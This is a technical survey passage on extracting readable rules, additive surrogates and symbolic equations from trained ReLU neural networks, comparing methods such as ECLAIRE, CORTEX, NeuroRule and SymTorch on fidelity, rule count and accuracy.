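Hidden units can provide a useful first split when the original inputs do not. At the corners, h1 is positive only at (1, 0) and h2 only at (0, 1). A tree with h1 and h2 as inputs can split on "h1 > 0" and reduce the entropy by 0.31 bits. That condition means "x1 is 1 and x2 is 0", which a greedy tree can learn from the original inputs because its first split also gains 0.31 bits.

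CRED, an early method for networks with one hidden layer, builds its rules through the hidden units in this way. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, extended the approach to several layers. A small example from Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, shows the layer-by-layer procedure. They trained a network with two inputs and hidden layers of four and two units on the XOR table, then worked backwards from the output:

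1. They fitted a C5.0 tree to the activity of the second hidden layer. It assigned class 0 if one unit's activity was at most −0.37, and class 1 otherwise.
2. They made this condition a new true-or-false target and fitted a tree to the first hidden layer. The condition was true if a certain unit's activity was at most 0.22 or above 0.75.
3. They made each of these conditions a target and fitted trees to the inputs. The unit's activity was at most 0.22 when both inputs were 0, and above 0.75 when both were 1.

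Together, the rules assign class 0 when the inputs are equal and class 1 when they differ, which is correct.

Trieu and Son keep the rules in layers and write them as an answer set program, a type of logic program. DeepRED instead merges them into rules that lead straight from the inputs to a class, which can multiply their number. Suppose a rule in the last hidden layer has three conditions, and three alternative rules in the layer below can make each condition true. DeepRED replaces each condition separately, so it must combine every alternative for one condition with every alternative for the others. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules. If each alternative has two conditions, each of the 27 rules has six. Repeating the step one layer further down, again with three alternatives per condition, turns each rule into 3⁶ = 729 rules, for a total of 19,683. REM-D, an optimised version of DeepRED,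 saves memory by substituting rules as soon as it extracts them, but its running time still grows exponentially.

ECLAIRE, by Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoids the multiplication by replacing a rule's conditions all at once:

1. Run the network on the training records and store its classes and the activity of every hidden layer.
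2. For each hidden layer, fit a C5.0 tree that predicts the network's class from that layer's activity, and turn it into rules.
3. For each rule, check on every record whether all its conditions hold together. This gives one true-or-false label per record.
4. Fit a new tree that predicts this label from the original inputs.
5. Keep the paths that end in "true" and attach the class of the hidden-layer rule to them.
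6. Pool the rules from all layers. A new case receives the class that most of its matching rules vote for, or a default class if no rule matches.

ECLAIRE adds the numbers of input rules produced by each hidden-layer rule, whereas DeepRED multiplies them. If one hidden-layer rule produces 12 input rules and another produces 15, ECLAIRE's total is 27. ECLAIRE also goes directly from each layer to the inputs, so errors do not build up from layer to layer. With C5.0, its running time grows no faster than dN³m for d hidden layers, N records and at most m units per layer.

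The vote makes the result harder to read than a single tree. A reader who finds one matching rule doesn't yet know the class, because other matching rules may outvote it.

### The XOR rule-extraction test

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared these methods on an XOR problem designed to be hard for greedy trees. They generated 1,000 points, each with 10 inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The class is the XOR of the first two inputs after rounding, and the other eight are irrelevant. A network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units reached 96.6% accuracy. DeepRED\* is their version of DeepRED, with C5.0 in place of the older C4.5. The results are averages over five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data is used once as the test set.

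| Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Number of rules | Conditions per rule | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 on the true labels | 52.6% | – | Empty rule set | 0 | 0.1 |
| C5.0 on the network's labels | 52.6% | 53% | Empty rule set | 0 | 0.2 |
| DeepRED\* | 87.3% | 88.1% | 9,150 | 4.8 | 391 |
| REM-D | 88.4% | 88.2% | 3,337 | 4.5 | 116 |
| ECLAIRE | 91.8% | 91.4% | 87 | 3.0 | 4 |

Both C5.0 trees assigned every case to one default class. Any threshold on any of the 10 inputs leaves roughly equal numbers of both classes on each side, so each of the two relevant inputs, on its own, looks no more useful for splitting than the eight irrelevant ones.

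However, Trieu and Son fitted a tree from the software package Weka to the true labels of data generated by the same recipe, and it reached 84.4%. A greedy tree can succeed if it accepts a first split whose small gain is due to chance, because later splits can then find the real pattern. The C5.0 runs used winnowing, an option that discards apparently useless inputs before the tree starts growing, which may explain the empty rule sets. The 53% is therefore partly a result of the settings.

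DeepRED\* extracted an average of 9,150 rules with a standard deviation of 16,010, which suggests that a single fold produced most of them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this variation to the substitution step, because small changes in the data can produce a very different tree and combining every alternative with every other multiplies these differences. For ECLAIRE the standard deviation was only 16. Its rules rarely included the eight irrelevant inputs, while many DeepRED\* and REM-D rules relied on them.

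Four rules with two conditions each describe the true relation completely (e.g. "if x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5, then class 1"). ECLAIRE extracted more than 20 times as many rules, and their predictions still differed from the network's in 8.6% of cases.

The paper also compares the methods on five other datasets, where going through the hidden units made much less difference:

| Dataset | Fidelity of C5.0 on the network's labels | Fidelity of ECLAIRE | Rules, C5.0 | Rules, ECLAIRE |
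|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 93.0% | 94.7% | 22 | 48 |
| Breast cancer, histological subtype | 89.3% | 89.4% | 13 | 30 |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 85.4% | 87.4% | 58 | 396 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 94.1% | 94.6% | 151 | 1,485 |
| Handwritten or printed letters, 26 classes | 60.3% | 55.7% | 468 | 1,219 |

ECLAIRE gained at most two points and produced two to ten times as many rules. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that it consistently outperforms standard rule learners, but it did worse on letter recognition. They suggest that with 26 classes, too few records satisfy each hidden-layer rule to train the second tree. Adding the original inputs as an extra layer raised fidelity to 64.7%, with 1,842 rules. DeepRED\* and REM-D reached only 4%, about the same as random guessing.

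A practitioner should therefore start with a plain decision tree trained on the network's labels, and switch to a method that uses the hidden units if that tree has poor fidelity and the inputs have low first-order but high total Sobol indices. If ECLAIRE is too slow or returns too many rules, using half of the training records cuts both the running time and the number of rules by about half, and lowered fidelity by no more than half a point in the paper's experiments.

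Trieu and Son repeated the 10-input XOR test with networks that had one hidden layer of 32 to 128 units. In the five configurations they report, the networks were 95.1% to 96.3% accurate and the extracted programs were 92.6% to 94% accurate. ECLAIRE was less stable on one of these configurations, with an accuracy of 99.5% in one fold and about 65% in another.

They call their measure fidelity, but it compares the program's accuracy with the network's, not how often the two agree. The best program was 94% accurate and its network 96.3%, so they could agree on as many as 97.7% of cases, or as few as 90.3% if they made their mistakes on different cases.

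A harder version of the test used the XOR of three inputs. Weka's tree fell to 52.3%, while the programs stayed above 80% for networks that were 90% to 92% accurate. In one of these programs, only a few hidden units appeared often in the rules, so Trieu and Son trained a new network with 10 hidden units instead of 128. The new network was 92.1% accurate, compared with 91.9% for the original. The programs are hard to read because they grow in proportion to the size of the network.

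### Fidelity and the number of rules

In *CORTEX*, Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) tested how much fidelity is lost with a shorter list of rules. Their method, also called CORTEX, is a query-only tree that penalises mistakes on rare classes more heavily. The penalty for mistaking a record of class i for class j is (Nᵢ + Nⱼ)/Nᵢ, where Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the sizes of the classes. With 900 common records and 100 rare ones, the penalty is 10 for missing a rare record and 1.11 for missing a common one. If a path ends with 80 common and 20 rare records, the total penalty is 200 for predicting "common" and 89 for predicting "rare", so the tree predicts "rare". This draws attention to classes that an ordinary tree might ignore, but in this group the rule disagrees with the network on 80 of 100 records.

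Kopanja and colleagues compared six extractors on eight public datasets, with 100 runs on each. Here are the averages over the eight datasets for networks with two hidden layers:

| Extractor | Fidelity | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Plain decision tree | 1.00 | 89 |
| CORTEX | 0.90 | 26 |
| C4.5-PANE | 0.90 | 915 |
| TREPAN | 0.73 | – |
| RxREN | 0.41 | 4 |
| REFNE | 0.31 | 2,329 |

The published rule counts for TREPAN are close to 1,500 on every dataset, with nearly identical standard deviations. They look like a running total carried over between runs, so the table omits them.

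Among RxREN, CORTEX and the plain tree, higher fidelity comes with more rules. But more rules do not guarantee higher fidelity. C4.5-PANE needed about 35 times as many rules as CORTEX for the same average fidelity. REFNE, which allows at most three conditions per rule, left many cases without a matching rule. On the waveform dataset its thousands of rules covered only 1.4% of cases, and on the mushroom dataset it found no rules.

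The plain tree's perfect score does not show that it would match the network on new cases. Kopanja and colleagues trained the networks on 70% of each dataset and fitted the extractors to the 30% held out as test data. They mention no other records for scoring. On all eight datasets, the tree's accuracy equals the network's test accuracy to three decimal places, as it would if the tree had memorised the network's answer for every test record. A tree with no size limit can always memorise these answers unless two identical records have different labels.

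Low robustness scores also suggest memorisation. These scores measure the share of predictions that stay the same after adding random noise to the inputs. The plain tree kept only 15% of its predictions on the abalone dataset and 13% on the yeast dataset. CORTEX did little better, with 18% and 21%.

The fidelity scores therefore show how well each extractor fits the answers it was trained on, which favours large trees. Measuring fidelity on held-out records could change the ranking, and might also help TREPAN. It scored low here, but outperformed C4.5 at explaining support vector machines in an earlier comparison cited by Kopanja and colleagues.

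### Evolving a short rule set

An evolutionary search can avoid the greedy first split because it judges a whole set of rules at once. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) starts with a population of 100 rule sets and scores each by the share of records on which it agrees with the network. The algorithm creates the next generation by combining rules from pairs of the better sets. It then randomly changes thresholds, adds or removes conditions and rules, and discards contradictions such as "age < 20 and age > 30". It repeats this for 200 generations. As in ECLAIRE, all matching rules vote, but here each vote has a weight.

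When agreement was the only goal, the rule sets became long. Kodavanti and colleagues therefore added a second goal, keeping the total number of conditions low, and searched for the best compromises between the two. They tested NeuroRule on three medical datasets (breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes), each with three ways of dividing the records. The average number of conditions in a rule set ranged from 39 to 197 without the second goal and from 1.5 to 14 with it.

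The networks learned only from records whose values all lay in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data. The table gives the accuracy on the remaining, unusual records, first for the network and then for the rule set without the conciseness goal.

| Dataset | Trained on middle 80% | Trained on middle 90% | Trained on middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 75.9% / 90.9% | 88.7% / 93.8% | 98.7% / 93.3% |
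| Heart disease | 77.7% / 82.9% | 74.4% / 84.4% | 71.9% / 85.7% |
| Diabetes | 69.2% / 70.0% | 69.7% / 70.6% | 71.7% / 70.8% |

The rules did better than the network in seven of the nine cases, but on ordinary records the network did better in eight of nine. Kodavanti and colleagues see this as a sign that short rules capture general principles, while the network also fits details that do not carry over.

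These figures measure accuracy on the true labels, but an explanation needs fidelity to the network. In the first breast cancer case, the rules were 15 points more accurate than the network on unusual records, so they must have disagreed with it on at least 15% of them. The rules may be the better classifier, but they misdescribe what the network does with the records on which they disagree.

The results also do not establish how much the network improves the rules. Kodavanti and colleagues used the same algorithm to evolve rule sets directly from the true labels. With the conciseness goal, these were more accurate than NeuroRule's in five of nine comparisons on ordinary records and five of nine on unusual ones. No difference exceeded 1.5 points.

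Sometimes the original training data are missing. Kodavanti and colleagues simulated this by drawing each input at random from its range and using the network to assign the class. Rule sets that evolved on these artificial records lost between 0.7 and 7.5 points of accuracy on real records. Random draws produce many combinations of values that never occur, and the rules have to follow the network's arbitrary behaviour there too. The rules may have lost accuracy without losing fidelity over the whole input range, but the paper does not report that fidelity.

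### Box-shaped rules and slanted boundaries

A rule whose conditions each compare one input with a constant describes a box with sides parallel to the axes. A ReLU unit's boundary depends on a weighted sum of inputs, so it can run at any angle. Rules of this kind can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of boxes.

In the running example, an accurate approximation takes many rules. The network has to decide whether x1 is greater than x2, so the boundary is the diagonal of the square. At best, n rules of the form "if x1 > a and x2 ≤ b" misclassify 1/(4n + 2) of the square, which is 10% for two rules, about 1% for 25 and about 0.1% for 250. Predicting the distance itself is no easier. A grid of 100 equal boxes reaches an R² of 0.97, although two linear formulas describe the function exactly.

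A long list of rules may mean only that the rule language is a poor match for the network. A typical sign of this is many rules that mention the same two inputs, with thresholds that rise together.

One remedy is to allow more kinds of conditions in the rules. NeuroRule allows a condition to compare two inputs, so "x1 > x2" takes one condition instead of a staircase of single-input conditions. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, calls rules oblique if their conditions can use any weighted sum of inputs. Oblique rules can follow a ReLU network's boundaries exactly, but a condition such as "0.8·age − 1.3·income + 0.4·debts > 2" is much harder to understand than "age > 40". Soft decision trees, which replace yes-or-no tests with gradual ones, also avoid the sharp steps but can no longer be read as simple if-then rules.

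Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies the same mismatch in the opposite direction, asking how well a network can approximate a tree. A tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a box. Kumar proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot reproduce this jump if the total size of its weights is limited, no matter how many units it has. But a smooth score can cross a chosen threshold exactly at the edge of the box, and then the network and the tree assign the same classes. The two can therefore agree on every class while their scores differ greatly, which matters if, for example, a bank uses the scores to set interest rates.

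For a few networks, a different logic removes the mismatch. In Łukasiewicz logic, statements can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. "Not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is max(0, a + b − 1), and "a or b" is min(1, a + b). *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) relies on the fact that a unit with weights of 1 and −1 and a suitable whole-number bias calculates the truth value of such a statement exactly. In the running example, h1 is "x1 and not x2", because max(0, x1 + (1 − x2) − 1) equals ReLU(x1 − x2). The whole network is "(x1 and not x2) or (x2 and not x1)", the usual definition of XOR, and this formula matches the network's output at every point in the square.

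Ordinary training almost never produces whole-number weights. Leandro uses special training methods that push weights towards them, so the approach suits new networks better than ones already trained. On MONK-3, a standard logic puzzle for learning algorithms, it produced a formula that uses only two inputs and is 97.2% accurate.

### Converting a ReLU network into a tree exactly

Every ReLU network has an exactly equivalent decision tree, as Aytekin argued in the 2022 paper *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*. The tree tests whether each hidden unit is on or off. For the running example, it first tests whether x1 − x2 is positive and then whether x2 − x1 is positive. It returns x1 − x2 if only h1 is on, x2 − x1 if only h2 is on, and 0 if both are off. The two units cannot both be on, so that branch is empty.

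In a deeper network, the tree's tests for the second layer depend on the results for the first. Once the tree has determined which first-layer units are on, each second-layer unit receives a known weighted sum of the original inputs, so a single comparison again determines whether it is on. At the end of the path, the state of every unit is known and the output is one linear formula.

The tree has a fidelity of 100%, but it doesn't simplify anything. A ReLU network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, the sizes in the XOR test, has 112 hidden units. Each full path would test up to 112 conditions, most of them on a weighted sum of all 10 inputs, and the complete tree could have up to 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, leaves. Many of these are impossible to reach because their conditions contradict each other, but there can still be far too many linear regions left to read. Pruning the tree to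 a readable size would make it an approximation again, so its fidelity would need to be tested like any other surrogate's.

### Proving that a rule always holds

Most extraction methods check their rules on a sample of records, so a rule that is correct on every record may still fail on other inputs. In a small network, it is easy to prove that a rule holds for all inputs. One rule for the running example is "if x1 > 0.9 and x2 < 0.1, the output is above 0.8". When both conditions hold, the output is x1 − x2, which is greater than 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the rule always holds.

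Wurm proves that checking a set of rules for a ReLU network is coNP-complete in general, even if each condition uses only one input. A single counterexample refutes a false rule, and anyone can check the counterexample by running the network. But no known method can confirm every true rule in a reasonable time, because the number of on-off patterns to rule out can grow exponentially with the number of units. As in the hardness proof for linear regions, Wurm encodes a logical formula in a network, so that confirming a rule means proving that the formula has no solution. This is again a worst-case result, and particular rules may be much easier to check.

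A set of rules may not determine a network's output even if every rule holds. Wurm proves that if a ReLU network's output is not constant, no finite set of rules linking a region of inputs to a range of outputs can single out its function. The output has a slope somewhere, and in a small enough box of inputs there, each of the rules' conditions is either true throughout or false throughout. Shifting inputs slightly within that box before they enter the network changes some outputs, but only to values the network already produced in the box, so every rule still holds.

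The result does not apply to rules that return a formula, such as "if x1 > x2, return x1 − x2". Oblique rules can still describe a ReLU classifier exactly, because the boundaries between its classes consist of finitely many flat pieces.

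## Fitting additive models and equations to the network

Rules that return a constant describe a sloping or curved output poorly, which is why |x1 − x2| needs so many boxes. Curves, equations and sets of linear models can follow a slope directly. An analyst fits all of them to a trained network in much the same way:

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as the training records without their labels.
2. Run the network on them and record its outputs. For a classifier, record scores or probabilities, because a probability of 0.7 carries more information than the class alone.
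3. Fit a readable function to these pairs of inputs and outputs.
4. Measure fidelity on inputs that played no part in the fit, and measure accuracy on the true labels separately.

The choice of inputs in step 1 can change the result completely. Here is the best additive surrogate (one curve per input, added together) for the running example on four sets of inputs:

| Inputs | Best additive surrogate | R² |
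|---|---|---|
| Both anywhere from 0 to 1 | x1² − x1 + x2² − x2 + 2/3 | 0.2 |
| Each either 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x1 from 0.5 to 1, x2 from 0 to 0.5 | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| x1 equal to x2 in every record | 0, or 5·x1 − 5·x2, or many others | Undefined, but no errors |

In the last row, both 0 and 5·x1 − 5·x2 match the network on every record, so the records are not enough to determine which surrogate is right. At (0.9, 0.4), however, the second returns 2.5 and the network returns 0.5. Strongly correlated inputs cause a milder form of the same problem, because the curve for one input can include part of another input's effect.

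### Additive surrogates

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted surrogates of the form

F̂(x) = h0 + h1(x1) + h2(x2) + … + hp(xp)

to ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. They chose the curves that minimise the average squared difference from the network's output. One version uses splines, which are smooth curves made of joined cubic pieces. The other uses many small decision trees, each limited to a single input, so that all the trees for one input add up to one step-shaped curve.

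To check that the curves describe the network and not just the data, they trained a second network with only eight hidden units on the same artificial data. Its error was 0.48, compared with 0.14 for the large network, and its curves were further from the true ones. In another test, they added 1 to the target in a bicycle rental dataset wherever humidity was between 55 and 65, and retrained the network. The new humidity curve had a bump of the right height in the right place.

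The curves can also reveal unintended behaviour. Credit scoring rules often require a score to move in only one direction as an input rises. In a network that Tan and colleagues trained on credit data, 15 of 16 such inputs behaved as expected, but the curve for "months since most recent trade open" rose where it should have fallen. When they varied this input in the network itself, the prediction rose for 70% of the records, so the curve showed the overall direction correctly but missed the exceptions.

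They compared the fitted curves with partial dependence curves and with curves that average an input's SHAP scores at each value of that input. The numbers are root mean squared differences from the network's output, so lower is better, and can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Splines | Trees | Partial dependence | Averaged SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
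| Loan scores | 1.71 | 1.74 | 3.85 | 4.83 |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.17 | 2.15 |
| Pneumonia risk | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Credit risk | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Tan and colleagues attribute the weaker results of partial dependence to curves that are too smooth. On the loan data, dependence between the inputs probably matters more than smoothness. If the inputs were independent, the partial dependence curves would already be the best additive surrogate, and a fitted one could not halve the error. The fitted curves do better because they adjust to the combinations of inputs that occur in the records. For the same reason, they show less reliably how the network responds when only one input changes.

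Interactions between inputs can also change the curves. Tan and colleagues added three interaction terms to their artificial formula, with every input between −1 and 1. The term x1·x2 left the curve for x2 unchanged, because its average over x1 is zero. The term |x3|^(2|x4|) averages 1/(2|x4| + 1) over x3, so it added a peak at zero to the curve for x4. A reader cannot tell from the peak whether x4 acts alone or together with x3. Adding the three terms raised the surrogate's error from about 0.08 to 0.35.

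In the running example, interaction makes up 80% of the variance. The additive surrogate returns 2/3 at all four corners of the square, where the network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0.

### Adding pairs of inputs

An additive model can represent interactions if it includes a surface h12(x1, x2) for each pair of inputs that interacts. On the bicycle data, adding these pairwise terms cut the surrogate's error on actual rentals from 0.98 to 0.60, compared with 0.38 for the network. If the network's errors are unrelated to the differences between the surrogate's predictions and the network's, the pairwise terms recovered about three quarters of the variance that the single curves had missed. One surface showed that demand peaks from 7 to 9 am and from 5 to 7 pm on working days, and at midday on other days.

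Interaction terms make the model harder to read. The 12 inputs of the bicycle data have 66 possible pairs, and the 46 inputs of the pneumonia data have 1,035. A reader also has to combine several displays to follow one input. Hour of day, for example, appears in its own curve, in the surface with working day, and in a three-way interaction that also involves temperature. The division between curves and surfaces isn't unique, because moving part of h1 into h12 leaves every prediction unchanged. Functional ANOVA makes the division unique by requiring each term to average to zero over each of its inputs.

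In the running example, adding a pairwise term raises the surrogate's R² from 0.2 to 1, but because there are only two inputs, the surrogate just reproduces the network's output as a surface and doesn't simplify it. With more inputs, an interaction detector such as the H-statistic helps to choose a few pairs, so that the surrogate stays smaller than the network.

### Imitation by trees

Researchers had earlier looked for one model that could copy all the interactions at once. In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (2015), Che, Purushotham and colleagues trained deep networks on the records of 398 intensive care patients, then fitted gradient boosted trees to the networks' predictions. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the error left by the previous ones, and adds up their outputs.

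The sum is accurate but hard to read, because with 100 trees of eight leaves each, a prediction adds up 100 numbers from 100 different paths. Che and colleagues concede that such an ensemble is harder to interpret than a single tree, but in their tests a single tree imitated the networks less well. An analyst can still rank the inputs by relevance, scoring each by how much the trees rely on it. The tree-based surrogate of Tan and colleagues is also an ensemble, but it is readable because each tree uses only one input.

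*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) uses a single tree with more powerful tests at its branching points. Each test calculates a weighted sum of all the inputs and converts it into a probability of going right. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, and the prediction comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. Gradient descent adjusts all the branching points together, which avoids the greedy first split that fails on XOR.

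Each tree was trained twice, once on the true labels and once with help from a network's predictions. The network for digits had convolutional layers, so it was not a pure multilayer network, and the one for letters was an ensemble rather than a single network.

| Dataset | Tree on true labels | Tree with the network's help | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
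| Connect 4 positions | 78.63% | 80.60% | – |
| Letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The network's help closed about half of the gap on digits but only a sixth on letters. These gaps are in accuracy on the true labels, and Frosst and Hinton do not measure how often the trees agree with the networks. They recommend using the tree in place of the network when explanations are essential, so fidelity matters less to them than to someone auditing the network.

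The depth-8 tree for digits explains a prediction with eight sets of 784 weights. A person can view each set as an image and see, for example, that the last question on one path tests for the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. Weights for tabular data such as age, income and debts don't form an image, so a person has to read them as a list of numbers.

### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for an equation without fixing its form in advance. An ordinary regression might find the best a and b in a + b·x, whereas symbolic regression also considers a·sin(b·x), x1/x2 and any other combination of the operators the user allows.

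*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, February 2026) is a software package that applies this search to a whole network or any part of it. It records the inputs and outputs of the chosen part and passes them to PySR, an existing search program. PySR stores each equation as a tree of operators, variables and constants, and measures its complexity by counting the nodes, with extra weight for operators such as sin. The search starts with several populations of random equations. It repeatedly picks a few equations, copies the one with the best mix of accuracy and simplicity, and changes the copy by altering a node or swapping a branch with another equation. Every so often it also simplifies equations and fine-tunes their constants.

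The result is a list of the best equation found at each level of complexity. To choose one, PySR gives each equation on the list the score

score = log(previous loss / loss) / (complexity − previous complexity),

where the loss is the equation's error and "previous" refers to the next simpler equation on the list. The highest score goes to the equation that reduces the error most, in proportion, for each added node.

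In one example, a network was trained to predict how particles move under an inverse-square force. The inputs to the search were the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles (Δx and Δy), the total distance (r), and the particles' masses and charges. The table lists the last five equations without most of their constants, and the scores are calculated from the published losses.

| Complexity | Form of the equation | Loss | Score |
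|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m2·Δx / r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m2·(Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m2·(Δx + 0.59·Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | The same, with a constant added to m2 | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

PySR chose the equation with complexity 18, which has the correct form. The margin over the equation before it was small.

Other selection rules can favour a different equation. Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, train a network whose units calculate functions such as squares, roots and sines, and remove connections until it is small enough to write as an equation. They rank the candidates by (N/2)·log(MSE) + λW, where N is the number of data points, MSE the mean squared error, W the number of connections left and λ a penalty usually between 0.25 and 1. Lower scores are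 better. With the 5,000 data points used for the particle search, reducing the error from 0.0128 to 0.0125 would lower the score by about 59. Two extra nodes, counted as connections, would raise it by at most 2, so this rule would choose the longest equation.

Jacobson and colleagues report all the candidate equations rather than choosing a best one. They warn that several equations can fit sparse data equally well and still imply different mechanisms. An analyst studying a trained network can reduce this risk by running it on more inputs, but only on inputs for which its behaviour is of interest.

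The search is also random, so a second run may return a different list. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) therefore ran the search 50 times and counted which parts of the equations kept appearing. The network combined probability estimates from 15 language models into one forecast. Douven fitted the equations to the network's outputs on 196 questions, then scored them separately against the real outcomes. The simplest useful equation measured only how much the models' estimates differed. A logistic regression, which is linear apart from its final conversion to a probability, forecast about as well as the network, so there was little nonlinearity for a longer equation to explain.

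### What SymTorch recovered

The particle experiments covered four forces, each with two equations to recover. In the standard design, one multilayer network calculates a message of 100 numbers for each pair of particles, and a second network turns the summed messages into accelerations. The search found the correct form for only four of the eight equations. When Tan, Soubki and Cranmer gradually cut the message to two numbers during training, the search found all eight, although one had an extra constant and another lacked one of the two directions. The two designs' errors in predicting accelerations were within 8% of each other, so high accuracy does not guarantee that the learned law is in one place where a search can find it.

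Three other networks learned solutions to physical equations from only ten data points each, with a penalty during training for violating the known physics. SymTorch recovered these formulas:

| System | True solution | Recovered equation |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | sin(3.142x)·e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t) |
| Vibrating string | sin(3.142x)·cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x)·cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | e^(−2t)·cos(19.90t), slightly shifted and rescaled | e^(−2.000t)·cos(19.625t) |

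These cases are favourable because each network had one or two inputs, the training penalty pushed it towards a function with a short formula, and the allowed operators included the ones in the answer. All three published equations have complexity 13, the size of such a product, so a user who did not know the solution would have to rely on the selection rule to find it.

In another experiment, equations replaced a small multilayer network inside a model of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. On the trajectory used for training, the equations had about twice the network's mean squared error. On 200 new trajectories, they predicted far better than the network did. This is a success for scientific prediction, but it also means the equations misdescribe the network on those trajectories.

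### Local equations and local linear models

When no short equation fits the whole input range, SymTorch can fit one around a single case. This method, SLIME, extends LIME, which fits a linear model to randomly altered copies of a case. SLIME instead fits an equation to both altered copies and the case's nearest neighbours in the real data.

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer compared LIME and SLIME on five cases from each of eight tabular datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. On the six classification datasets, SLIME's probabilities at the case itself were closer to the network's for 27 of 30 cases, with two ties. But agreement at a single point can be misleading. For one case in the Adult income data, SLIME was much closer than LIME at the case itself, with a divergence of 0.04 compared with 0.38, but much worse over the neighbourhood, with a cross-entropy of 15.94 compared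 with 1.17.

On the two regression datasets, the measure was R² over the neighbourhood, weighted towards points near the case:

| Dataset | LIME, five cases | SLIME, five cases |
|---|---|---|
| California house prices | −39.6, −74.1, −6.6, −30.1, −31.6 | −0.17, 0.21, 0.81, −0.07, −0.18 |
| Concrete strength | −22.9, −13.9, −54.8, 0.69, −9.4 | 0.21, 0.62, −0.74, 0.81, 0.22 |

SLIME did best in all ten cases, but in four of them its R² was below 0, meaning it did worse than predicting a constant. The equation for one of these four, a California district, is 1.43·income/occupancy − 0.36·rooms. It is easy to read, but that is of little use when its R² is −0.17.

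A lack of curvature cannot explain scores as low as LIME's. A linear model fitted by least squares to points from the test neighbourhood would score about 0 or better, because a fit with all slopes at zero already scores about 0. The comparison used LIME's default settings, which draw points from across the range of the training data and sort numerical inputs into bins, while SLIME was trained on points close to the case. Much of SLIME's advantage may therefore come from where it samples. Fitting a linear model to SLIME's points would separate the effect of sampling from that of curvature.

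### The choice of operators

SymTorch's default operators are addition, multiplication, 1/x, sin and exp. No equation built from these operators, however long, can reproduce the running example exactly, because every such equation is smooth wherever it is defined, while |x1 − x2| has a sharp bend where x1 = x2.

The search would still find good approximations, such as

1/7 + (8/7)·(x1 − x2)²,

which is the best equation of the form a + b·(x1 − x2)². Its R² over the square is 0.91, far above the additive surrogate's 0.2, and it correctly shows that only the difference between the inputs matters. But it returns 1/7 where the inputs are equal and the network returns 0, and 9/7 at the corners where the network returns 1. Near the diagonal it is almost flat, although the network's output there changes as fast as anywhere else.

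Allowing the absolute value gives the exact formula, |x1 − x2|, in four nodes: the absolute value, the minus sign, x1 and x2. The maximum also works, as max(x1 − x2, x2 − x1), and so does a square root of a square, as √((x1 − x2)²). Since ReLU is a maximum, it makes sense to allow max or the absolute value when searching for an equation for a ReLU network. But each operator allowed enlarges the search, and an exact formula for a deep network may need to use these operators a great many times.

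Adding inputs enlarges the search faster still, because the number of possible equations grows combinatorially with the number of variables. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer name this as a main limit. To replace the multilayer networks inside a language model, each with 1,536 inputs and outputs, they first had to compress the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to eight. For most layers, the compression caused nearly all the increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text, normally about 11 here), and the equations added little. In the second layer, however, compression alone raised perplexity by 5, while compression with equations raised it by 1,982.

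Their other main limit is that a network may spread one function over several parts, as with the messages of 100 numbers, so an equation for one part describes only a fragment of that function. They recommend designing the network so that each part has to learn a separate function, but an analyst who receives a finished network cannot do this.

### A few linear models, each with its own region

A ReLU network is already a collection of linear formulas, so another option is to merge its many linear regions into a manageable number. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, published such a method in September 2026:

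1. Train a student network with one wide hidden layer to copy the original network. A deep network can have a different on-off pattern for almost every record, and a single layer usually has far fewer patterns.
2. For each record, list which of the student's hidden units are on, and cluster these lists into a chosen number of groups.
3. Fit a linear model for each group. The prediction is a weighted average of these models, with nearly all the weight on one of them.
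4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts a record's group from its inputs, to explain why the record belongs there.

The running example suits this method because its two linear regions become the two groups, and the sign of x1 − x2 separates them. In larger networks, the clustering can go wrong because it ignores the units' output weights. Two records that differ in one influential unit count as more similar than two that differ in several units with almost no effect on the output.

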